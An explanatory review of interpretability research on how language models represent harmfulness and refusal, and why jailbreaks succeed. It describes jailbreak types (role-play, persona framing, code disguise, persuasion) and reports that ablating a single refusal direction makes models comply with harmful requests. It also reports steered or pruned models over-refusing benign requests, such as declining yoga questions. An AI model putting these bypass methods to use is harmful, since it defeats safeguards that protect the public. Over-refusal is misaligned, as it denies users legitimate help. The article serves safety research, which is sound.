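# Why a language model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply

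## What lies between the end of a request and the start of the reply?

A large language model writes text one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of a word. Companies that build chat assistants on such models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and researchers call a model with this training *aligned*. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an aligned model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People have found many, from role-play scenarios to strings of apparent gibberish.

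Researchers who record a language model's *activations*, the numbers inside it, have reported requests that the model answers even though its activations mark them as harmful at the end of the user's message. Some jailbreaks may work by disguising a request so well that the model fails to register it as harmful, but in these cases the failure comes later. The first place to look is the few tokens between the end of the message and the start of the reply. Almost everything known about these tokens comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can inspect, and most of the models studied are small. Whether the largest commercial systems work the same way is mostly a guess.

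### One request, token by token

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the question "How to make a bomb?" with the same question about a cake. Before the model receives either question, software wraps it in a *chat template*, fixed formatting that marks who is speaking and where the model's turn begins (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In the format of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, five tokens follow the question mark: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. The model then writes an assistant's answer because that is the most plausible continuation of the text.

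Two positions in this sequence matter throughout. The *instruction end* is the last token of the user's message, here the question mark, and the first position at which the model has processed the whole request. The *response start* is the last token before the reply, here the second line break. The *template tokens* are the fixed tokens after the message, up to and including the response start. Their number varies between models, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that this can change the best place to take a measurement. Some templates are longer than this one, such as Qwen3's with reasoning mode switched off, which ends in an empty block where the reasoning would have gone. Every template has an instruction end and a response start, so *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026)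 uses those two positions as anchors when comparing fifteen models.

The template tokens between the request and the reply are the same whether the user asks about a bomb or a cake. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues noticed that a model may stop refusing a prompt when the closing tag is missing, so part of the refusal process seems to happen at these tokens. Because the tokens are identical in both cases, any information there that distinguishes a bomb from a cake must have come from the request.

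### How information gets from one position to another

At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, known as the *residual stream*. It begins as a stock vector for that token and then passes through a stack of layers, 24 in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and 80 in a Llama model, from Meta, with 70 billion. Each layer adds to the vector twice. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with xᵢ for the vector at position i, the two additions are:

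x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

As the subscripts show, the MLP, a small network that transforms one vector at a time, takes in only what is already at position i, while attention takes in positions 1 to i. Attention is therefore the only way information passes between positions, and it passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention restricted in this way is called *causal attention*.

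Attention consists of many *heads* working in parallel. A head at a given position assigns weights to the earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to its own position's stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that which positions a head attends to is separate from what it copies from them. A head can therefore attend to the right word and still copy nothing useful.

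Under the one-way rule, the effect of a jailbreak depends partly on whether its text comes before or after the harmful request. In the pair from Hu and colleagues, the vectors on "How to make a" are identical in both versions because later text cannot affect them. Text that an attacker appends after a harmful request likewise leaves the vectors on the harmful words unchanged, and can affect only what later positions pick up from them. Text placed before the request, such as a role-play scenario, can affect all the vectors that follow, including those on the harmful words.

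The model converts the last layer's vector at the response start into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and draws the first token of the reply from those scores. If the model is going to open with a refusal, that must be readable from this vector. Refusals are also very formulaic. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the recorded outputs of one audio-capable Qwen model, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Researchers therefore often estimate refusal from the probability of a refusing first token instead of generating whole replies.

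### Two steps, a short cut and a deadline

In "How to make a bomb?", the harmful word is next to the end of the instruction. A jailbreak prompt may be hundreds of tokens long, with the harmful sentence somewhere in the middle. For the model to recognise the request at the end of the instruction and refuse it at the start of the response, attention has to carry the relevant information twice, first from the harmful words to the end of the instruction, then across the template to the start of the response.

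An attention head at the response start can also attend directly to the harmful words, bypassing the instruction end. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contribute most to refusal at the last position of a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found that they normally attend to the instruction, which includes the instruction end and much else. So the instruction end is a good place to take a reading, but the information need not pass through it, and a strong reading there does not guarantee that later computation uses it.

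The model must also detect harm in an early enough layer for it to affect the reply. An attention head in layer 21 can use only the output of the first 20 layers. If a 32-layer model doesn't represent harm at the end of the instruction until after layer 20, twelve layers remain to move that information to the start of the response and turn it into an apology.

Information can thus be lost across positions, when no attention head copies it, or across layers, after it has arrived. Elhage and colleagues, who worked with toy models of at most two layers, note that what a layer writes into the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. The information can also remain intact at the start of the response but never affect the output. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the aligned models studied, early attention supplies most of the separation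 between harmful and harmless requests, while MLPs near the final layer write most of the refusal. If those late MLPs failed, the earlier evidence of harm would remain but might not lead to a refusal.

### Finding a direction

To talk about a "harm signal" at all, one needs a way to find it among thousands of numbers. The usual method is the *difference of means*. Run the model on n harmful requests and m harmless ones, record the vector x at one chosen layer and position each time, average each group and subtract:

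r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful) − (1/m) Σ x(harmless)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (5, 4) and (3, 6), with mean (4, 5). Two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). The harmful mean minus the harmless mean is r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length one. A request's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful mean scores 6.4 and the harmless mean 1.4. A new request at (2, 4) scores 4.4, slightly closer to the harmful mean's score.

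Researchers call the result of this subtraction the *harmfulness direction* when they compute it at the end of the instruction, and the *refusal direction* when they compute it at the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues argue that the harmfulness direction is separate from refusal. The two names are interpretations that need their own evidence, because both directions come from the same formula and can come from the same requests.

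One reason to measure at the template tokens is that the subtraction picks up every average difference between the harmful and harmless groups, wanted or not. In the data behind *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. This is a serious problem when measuring at the end of the instruction, because the measurement is taken on the token that differs. In 71 of 75 training runs, that final token explained how requests scored along the supposed harm direction. Template tokens avoid this problem because they are the same for every request. *COSMIC* (2025) gives a similar reason for measuring there, which is that less of the request's subject matter gets into the vector, and adds that the model is by then preparing its first word.

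### What the tools can show

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations. The standard version computes σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b until harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have found something correlated with harm, such as topic or vocabulary, rather than harm itself. Probes and differences of means don't always agree. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that hedge because they lack knowledge rather than for safety, found that the raw difference of means included topical content that the probe's direction left out.

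*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations x during a run, giving x + αv, to see how behaviour changes. In the toy example, adding r to the harmless point (2, 0) moves it to (5, 4), the same position as a harmful point. If the model now refuses a harmless request, the direction can cause refusal, but steering may have made the model treat the request as dangerous or may only have made "I'm sorry" a more likely opening. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that edits which restore refusal under role-play can also make models refuse benign requests, so the return of refusal doesn't prove that the model is again judging requests correctly.

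*Ablation* instead deletes the component of x along a direction r̂, leaving x − (r̂·x) r̂. It moves both the harmful point (5, 4) and the harmless point (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96), so no later layer could distinguish them. If refusals disappear after ablation, then in that setting they depended on the direction, but this doesn't show what the direction means. Good experiments also delete random directions, to rule out that any deletion would have the same effect. In the audio study, random deletions barely changed the lean toward refusal.

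*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Hu and colleagues copied vectors from the bomb run into the cake run, one position and three consecutive layers at a time, and checked whether the model now refused to explain cakes. They had to let the model finish its sentence, because some patches produced "I'm" followed by "happy". Patching the words before "bomb" had no effect, since causal attention prevents those positions from using information from later words. Patching "bomb" itself caused refusals from the early layers on. The effect was strongest at the next token, in the middle layers, then faded over the following positions and partly recovered at the last one. Forty more pairs showed a similar early peak and decline.

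In this example the next token is the question mark, which is the instruction end. A patch that triggers refusal shows that the copied vector was enough to cause refusal in that run. But the patch also copies everything else in the vector, and it doesn't show which route the information takes without intervention. The result therefore doesn't establish that information about harm travels toward the reply and weakens on the way. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly take their own replacement experiments to show influence on the reply, but not a pathway.

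### The refusal direction

A 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which set off much of this research, combined several of these tools to study 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference of means at every layer and template position. They considered only the directions that caused refusals when added and barely changed answers to harmless requests when removed, and kept the one whose removal did most to prevent refusals. Removing this single direction made the models mostly comply with a set of 100 harmful requests they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model from Google declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

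In 9 of the 13 models, the best refusal direction came from the response start. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the fifth token from the end, which is the template marker directly after the user's message. The harmfulness and refusal directions therefore come from neighbouring tokens in those two models, and a researcher who is off by one token measures the wrong direction.

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect on the model's behaviour. They said they did not know what it represents and that it might stand for "harm" or "danger". Their experiments show clearly that refusal in these models depends on a single direction that can be removed, but they don't show what earlier computation produces that direction.

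The vocabulary in the papers can mislead, because some use "instruction" in their names for template tokens. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) measure at the "last instruction token", by which they mean the "end of instruction" tag, a template token. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) likewise counts Llama 2's closing tag among the "final instruction token positions", and *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses "end-of-instruction" for template positions. Ball and colleagues report that effective jailbreaks generally lower a model's perception of harm, but a measurement at a template token may reflect the coming refusal instead. They recognised this problem and repeated the analysis with an average over all tokens.

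### Three ways to fail

When a model complies with a harmful request, the failure could have occurred in at least three places, though these are hypotheses for now.

| Hypothesis | At the instruction end | At the response start |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition failure | No sign of harm | Usually no refusal signal |
| Transfer failure | Harm represented | No refusal signal |
| Override | Usually harm represented | Refusal signal present, but the text that follows goes against it |

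Transfer failure is the one that would explain a model that registers harm and still complies, but the evidence rarely shows that the transfer itself failed. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a high reading at one position and a low reading at another under role-play, and they explicitly decline to call this pattern an identified mechanism. The pattern would appear if the information never left the end of the instruction, or if it reached the start of the response but the last layers didn't use it.

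The categories also depend on how harmfulness is measured. If the harmfulness direction actually tracks topic or punctuation, an apparent "transfer failure" may be a recognition failure that the probe missed, because a disguised request can still have a visible topic. Real attacks also need not fall into one row. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of jailbreak on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Persona framing left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, as transfer failure predicts. Disguising requests as computer code left both signals low, which looks like recognition failure. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal, but the refusal signal was active and the model still complied.

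## What is the evidence that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate?

Transfer failure is possible only if recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate inside the model. Ordinary behaviour can't establish this, because an aligned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. A vector that separates the two groups of requests might therefore reflect harm, refusal or both, and researchers often used the refusal direction to measure harmfulness too. Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) made the main case that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate.

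Models refuse markedly fewer harmful requests when the template tokens that close the user's message are missing. The last token of the request can already attend to every word of it, so if recognising harm were enough to produce a refusal, the model shouldn't need those closing tokens. This is weak evidence on its own, because a prompt without them also departs from the format in which the model learned to refuse.

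### Requests the model gets wrong

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the team used plain requests, with no jailbreak. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. There are four groups of requests when these mistakes are combined with the harmful requests the models refuse and the harmless ones they answer.

The two groups that the model handles correctly serve as reference points. At each position and layer, the average vector of the refused harmful requests gives a centre c₁, and the average vector of the accepted harmless requests gives a centre c₂. The question is which centre the other two groups lie closer to. One version of the score for a vector x is:

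s(x) = cos(x, c₁) − cos(x, c₂)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive score places a request with the refused harmful ones.

| Group | Closer centre at the instruction end | Closer centre at the response start |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
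| Harmless, but the model refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

So vectors at the end of the instruction tend to group by harm, and vectors at the start of the response tend to group by what the model goes on to do. This result depends heavily on which token the vectors come from. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, which in Llama 2 meant every template token and the three tokens before them. When they averaged over the middle layers, only vectors at the end of the instruction grouped both the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused by harm in all the models.

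That token has the weakness described earlier, since harmful and harmless requests may end differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found the problem bad enough to stop using the harm direction as a comparison for its refusal direction. Mishra and colleagues have since retested on fifteen models whether the reading at the end of the instruction tracks harm at all.

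### Why the clusters don't settle it

Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the model refuses. At the start of the response, the request's vector lies among those of refused harmful requests. The vector there may encode a decision to refuse, or it may encode a second estimate of harm that the word "kill" has made too high. In the second case, the model would have only estimates of harm, a good one at one token and a bad one a few tokens later, and refusal would follow the later estimate. Both accounts predict the same clusters, so collecting more clusters of this kind wouldn't show which is right. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

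Simple steering also doesn't show whether recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate, because adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests makes the models refuse them.

The large angle between the harm and refusal directions, roughly 84 degrees in Llama 2 (a cosine of only about 0.1), is limited evidence that they are separate, because there are reasons to expect a large angle whatever the model is doing. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively vary along in four open models. The estimate was between 8 and 15 at the template token where the refusal decision is readable, and above 33 at content tokens in three of the same models. Content and decision are readable at different tokens, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the architecture itself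 favours near-right angles between them.

Perpendicular (orthogonal) directions aren't necessarily independent. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first for harm and the second for refusal, so that the two directions are perpendicular. If the next layer copies the first number into the second, refusal depends entirely on harm, even though the directions are still perpendicular. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, 2025) makes the general point that orthogonality alone doesn't imply independence when one intervenes on a model.

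### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which perceiving harm and producing refusal words would push the answer in opposite directions. They turned each request into a statement, such as "User wants to make a cake", and then asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. In ordinary chat, "Certainly" typically starts a helpful reply and "No" is associated with refusals, but in this test a harmful request calls for "Certainly".

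They then steered the model with each direction and looked at the answer. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
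| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

For the cake request, the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that only made refusal words more likely would have favoured "No". The refusal direction leaves the answer at "No", but this is weaker evidence, because a direction with no effect would give the same result.

In the last row, adding the refusal direction to the bomb request changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the model now says that making a bomb couldn't cause harm. If the refusal direction represented perceived danger, adding more of it should have reinforced "Certainly". This is the best evidence against the idea that the start of the response just holds a second, less accurate estimate of harm.

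The results are tendencies, since the model only "generally" keeps its original answer to harmless requests when steered along the refusal direction. When Zhao and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, since a model that really refused would decline to answer. They replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may elicit refusal words directly without any broader decision to decline. They expected a mix of answers like "No" and actual refusals if the model were free to answer in its own words. So the experiment separates a judgement about harm from a push towards negative words, which may not amount to deciding to refuse.

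The harmfulness direction may also change from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Zhao and colleagues also applied their measurements to jailbreak prompts and to models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. They used the harmfulness readings to build a detector called Latent Guard, but the case for separation doesn't depend on any of these extensions.

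### Turning up recognition

If recognition and refusal are separate, it should be possible to strengthen one without strengthening the other. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Knowing without Acting*, using Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first disabled the attention heads most responsible for refusal, then trained a probe to tell harmful requests from benign ones. They reasoned that any difference remaining between the two groups must be recognition, so the probe gave them a direction for recognition. They took a second direction, for refusal, from what the disabled heads normally add to the model's representation of a harmful request beyond what they add for a benign one.

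In one test, researchers kept the refusal heads disabled, gave the model harmful requests and added the recognition direction at increasing strengths. The output became increasingly explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0% at every strength. This shows that recognition, however strong, did not trigger refusal by any other route while those heads were disabled. It doesn't show that recognition and refusal are unconnected in an intact model, where recognition may normally lead to refusal through those heads.

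Wu and colleagues also steered intact models, using 100 prompts that could be read as innocent or sinister. Half called for a story and half for instructions. When asked for an effective way to silence someone, for example, the unsteered Llama model suggested a calm, firm tone. Adding the recognition direction raised the number of sinister readings from 8 to 96 in Qwen and from 27 to 74 in Mistral. Qwen refused 90 of those 96 prompts, and Mistral refused 69 of those 74. Making a prompt look harmful therefore nearly always made these two models refuse it, as one would expect if recognition normally drives refusal.

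Llama, by contrast, read prompts as sinister in 42 cases but refused in only 4. In the other 38, it wrote dark content with warnings attached. Wu and colleagues treat this as recognition without refusal, the "knowing without acting" of their title. But some of the dark content was fiction, such as a comic story about a beagle that became one about a snarling beast. They note that the prompts don't technically break any rules, so there may have been nothing for the model to refuse.

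The evidence that models can refuse when no harm is present is more straightforward. Adding the refusal direction to benign prompts made intact models refuse, though the rate varied widely. On one set of 100 everyday instructions, refusals rose from zero to 96 in Llama, 42 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. On a second set, the figures were 64, 6 and 28.

The paper also reports that the two directions point in nearly opposite ways in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, and become about as unrelated as random vectors in late ones. Wu and colleagues read this as recognition and refusal coming apart with depth, and call it the root cause of jailbreak vulnerability. Some of the early opposition may come from the arithmetic. Write H and B for the vectors of harmful and benign requests, with "on" and "off" for the state of the refusal heads. The formula for the refusal direction is:

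(H_on − H_off) − (B_on − B_off) = (H_on − B_on) − (H_off − B_off)

The last bracket is the recognition difference, and it has a minus sign, so a refusal direction computed this way will tend to point away from the recognition direction unless the first bracket cancels the effect. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the angles that recognition and refusal are separate.

### Removing weights

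Another way to test for separate mechanisms is to damage one and see whether the other survives. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this by *pruning* a model, which means setting some of its weights (the parameters learned in training) to zero. They estimated how much the model's harmful answers depend on each weight, spared the weights that ordinary tasks also need, and pruned those that scored highest among the rest. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a Llama model with 8 billion. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had essentially no effect.

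The team then compared four abilities: writing a harmful answer, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm by answering yes or no. The table gives the results for three of them before and after pruning the weights behind harmful answers.

| Model | Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmless | Quality of explanations (1 to 5) |
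|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.55 | 99% | 98% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.04 | 100% | 68% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before | 0.17 | 99% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after | 0.00 | 90% | 88% | 3.9 |

After pruning, the models produced almost no harmful output but could mostly still detect harm and explain it. Detection did get worse in some ways, and the pruned Llama model labelled about a third of harmless requests as harmful. The pruned models also refused very readily. Qwen refused 99% of the time when asked only to explain why a request was harmful, so Orgad and colleagues had to supply the opening words of the answers to find out what the model could still do.

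They repeated the procedure for each of the other abilities and compared the sets of weights using the *Jaccard index*, the number of weights two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The index was below 0.033 for every pair. Two sets of 1,000 weights with 60 in common would score about 0.031, so the sets overlap little.

The main result shows that a model can lose the ability to write harmful text and still recognise harm. This bears only indirectly on why a model complies with a request it recognises as harmful, because a jailbroken model has both abilities but does not refuse. The comparison between recognising harm and refusing is more relevant, but its results are less clear.

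With its detection weights pruned, Qwen answered "no" for 99% of harmful requests when asked whether they were harmful. Given harmful requests directly, it still refused 81% of the time, down from 100%. The model could be refusing without recognising harm, but pruning may instead have damaged its ability to say "yes" and left recognition intact. The pruned model also answered "no" for every harmless request, and its average score on a group of standard benchmarks, some of which consist of yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

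In Llama, Orgad and colleagues couldn't isolate detection. As they pruned more, detection, factual knowledge and coherence declined together. Removing refusal also damaged detection in both models. Qwen then classified only 63% of harmful requests as harmful, and Llama classified only 61% of harmless ones as harmless. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the abilities depend on each other indirectly, even though their weights overlap little. Refusal and explicit detection therefore separate less cleanly from each other than either does from writing harmful text.

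### Separate variables without a lost signal

If recognition and refusal are separate variables, as reply inversion suggests, a model can register harm and still comply. Its compliance doesn't necessarily mean that a signal was lost between recognition and refusal.

In the worked example with two-number vectors, harmful requests scored 6.4 on average, harmless ones 1.4, and a new request 4.4, slightly closer to the harmful average. If the model refuses only requests that score above 5, it will answer the new one, and a researcher will count it as a harmful request that the model recognised and accepted. But the score could have reached the response start unchanged and still been too low to trigger a refusal. Some of the accepted harmful requests in the clustering experiment may be mild cases of this kind.

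The model refuses some harmless requests even though it represents them as harmless at the last token of the instruction. A threshold on harmfulness at that token can't explain these refusals, so something else must contribute, possibly attention from the start of the response directly to an alarming word.

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse can be separate but still closely connected. Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction changed refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of directions for moral content. By contrast, the effect on explicit moral judgement kept growing as more directions were swapped. So refusal in this model uses information about harm, but only a small part of the moral information available. The same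 test suggested that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content, and was inconclusive for Qwen. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* finds that in a much smaller Qwen model (1.7 billion parameters), the activations related to harm and to refusal contain both shared and separate information.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) also gives evidence that a model can have safety information that has little control over its actions. It studies AI agents, models that choose and carry out actions, which sometimes judge an action unsafe and take it anyway. Probes trained on an agent's explicit safety judgements could still detect safety information in the agent while it was choosing what to do. Steering that strongly changed those judgements had a much smaller and less reliable effect on what the agent chose to do.

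*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies requests written in codes, distinguishes attacks that leave the model's representation of harm intact but disrupt its use from attacks that degrade the representation itself. The distinction matters in practice because the first kind calls for repairing how the model uses the representation, while the second calls for more or better safety data. Refusal rates can't show which has happened. The paper tried to determine this with a probe but withdrew the attempt.

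## Is the signal at the end of the request really a recognition of harm?

So far, "recognising harm" has meant a reading at the end of the instruction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That reading could track words and topics common in harmful requests rather than harm itself, or it could be an early trace of the decision to refuse. If it only tracks vocabulary, a model that "recognises" a harmful request and complies may have detected little more than a word such as "bomb". Researchers have tested this by using the reading as a harm detector and examining its errors.

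### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built their detector, Latent Guard, on the score from their clustering experiment, which compares a request with refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. Latent Guard averages this score over all layers at the end of the instruction and flags the request if the average is zero or higher. The model computes the vectors anyway, so the check adds almost no computation and finishes before the reply begins.

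Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The biggest difference was on persuasion prompts, which use an argument to make a harmful request sound legitimate. Among those that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8%. At face value, Qwen2's activations marked three quarters of these requests as harmful, and Qwen2 answered them anyway. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harm reading, which they call the model's "internal belief" about harm.

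But all of those persuasion prompts were harmful, so "right 75% of the time" means that Latent Guard flagged 75% of them. A detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues checked for false alarms on plain harmless requests that the models wrongly refuse, but not on harmless requests in the same persuasive or jailbreak-style wrapping.

### A judgement of the request or a plan for the reply

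In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues published a much larger test on fifteen open chat models of up to 32 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. They compared 38 *readers*, which are rules that turn the activations at one position into a harm score. Nineteen used activations at the end of the instruction, and the other 19 used activations at the start of the response. The readers included Latent Guard, several kinds of probe and several refusal directions.

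They treat any such score as a mixture:

score = a × judgement + b × plan + noise

The judgement combines features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and what it asks for. The plan is the model's tendency to refuse the request. A score that mostly reflects the plan can't show that a model recognised harm and complied anyway, because the score falls whenever the tendency to refuse falls. It can still look like an excellent harm detector, because aligned models refuse most harmful requests.

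We can't recover a and b from the scores, because the model forms its plan from the same request that it judges. Mishra and colleagues instead looked at prompts on which two models disagree. The score can predict both models' refusals on these prompts if it reflects each model's own plan, but not if it is a judgement that both models share, because one model refuses exactly where the other answers.

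Suppose models A and B disagree on four prompts:

| Prompt | A | B | Shared score | A's own plan | B's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Refuses | Answers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Answers | Refuses | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Answers | Refuses | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For each model, the statistic takes every pair of one refused and one answered prompt and finds the fraction in which the refused prompt has the higher score. It then adds the two models' fractions and subtracts one. With the shared score, the fractions are 0.75 for A (three of four pairs) and 0.25 for B (one of four), so the statistic is 0. With the models' own plans, the fractions are 1.0 for A and 0.75 for B, so the statistic is 0.75. A shared score always gives 0, however good or bad it is at detecting harm.

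On a set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's median value over pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the start of the response. By comparison, the probability that the reply opens with a refusing word, which is about as direct a measure of a plan to refuse as one can get, reached a value of 0.45. This was well short of 1 partly because the refusal labels, which came from matching phrases in the reply, contain errors.

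A second test supports the same conclusion and shows how easily a reading can seem to follow a model's decision. Among harmful prompts, Latent Guard at the end of the instruction scored a refused prompt above an answered one 71% of the time. But a classifier that used only the prompt's word counts, with no data from the model, did so 62% of the time, because models in general refuse worse-looking requests more often. When Mishra and colleagues compared only prompts that equally many other models had refused, Latent Guard's figure fell to 59% and was clearly above chance in only 6 of the 15 models. At the start of the response, Latent Guard's figure was 90%, and it was still 76% after the same control.

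Mishra and colleagues confirm the main claim, that the two positions carry different information, on far more models. The reading at the end of the instruction is mostly not the decision to refuse. However, the disagreement test can't rule out a plan shared by all the models. In six models, mostly ones that refuse a lot, the reading at the end of the instruction also partly followed the model's own mistaken refusals of harmless prompts.

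They also read Latent Guard's score one layer at a time at the start of the response. In the first 40% of the layers, the score was as independent of the decision as it was at the end of the instruction. It began to follow the decision at 40% to 50% of the model's depth, or around layers 13 to 16 of a 32-layer model.

### How well it detects harm

Every detector did well when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. Even the word-counting classifier ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones at least 96% of the time. Mishra and colleagues therefore tested the detectors on 2,248 existing requests reworded to look like the opposite class. Some of the harmful requests had slang or misspellings, some had persuasive framing, and some had jailbreak-style wrappers. The harmless requests either had the same kind of jailbreak wrapper or used a violent word innocently, such as asking for synonyms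 of "happy" that one can "murder" in an essay.

A detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so they set each detector's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. The typical model refused 4.5% of the 536 harmless prompts, or about 24. The table gives medians over the fifteen models. The first and last rows use Latent Guard's original recipe, with 100 training examples per class, while the probe and the first two text classifiers had 2,000.

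| Detector | Input | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Instruction end | 22.5% |
| Word-counting classifier | Text only | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | Instruction end | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | | 32.1% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text only | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text only | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard's formula, moved | Response start | 43.9% |

If a model recognised harm at the end of the instruction and then often lost that information, a detector at that position should catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses. Latent Guard, which is such a detector, caught fewer in 13 of the 15 models and more in none. Training it on twenty times as much data barely helped.

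The linear probe did better, but it only tied with a classifier on *sentence embeddings*, vectors that a small separate language model computes from the text. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the reading is a judgement based on the request's wording. That is fair if "wording" includes meaning, since a sentence embedding already captures a good deal of it. The probe also ranked prompts better than the word-counting classifier in 14 of the 15 models, so the activations hold more than a list of suspicious words. A commercial classifier that sees only the prompt caught 67%, so the text contained more evidence of harm than any of these detectors found.

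The retest also helps explain the original gap of 75% to 17.8%. At its standard threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasion prompts whose plain versions it flags, but it still ranked them well above harmless prompts. It beat Latent Guard at this ranking in all fifteen models. Qwen2 wasn't one of them, but the original gap probably had a lot to do with where the two thresholds were set. Persuasion, where Latent Guard had seemed strongest, turned out to be a weakness that more training data didn't fix.

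### Harmless requests in the same disguise

The most important result for the study of jailbreaks comes from putting harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers as harmful ones. In Gemma-3-12B, Latent Guard at its published threshold flagged 89% of the wrapped harmful requests, but it also flagged 79% of the wrapped harmless ones. The high detection rate is therefore not strong evidence that the model recognises the harm inside the wrapper. In Qwen3-32B the errors went the other way. Latent Guard flagged only 3% of the harmless requests, but only 20% of the harmful ones.

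A detector that flags at random has two error rates that add up to 100%. Latent Guard's rates added up to between 78% and 96% across the fifteen models, and Llama Guard 3's added up to 50%. So at this threshold, Latent Guard mostly responded to the wrapper, and the models differed mainly in whether a wrapper raised or lowered the score.

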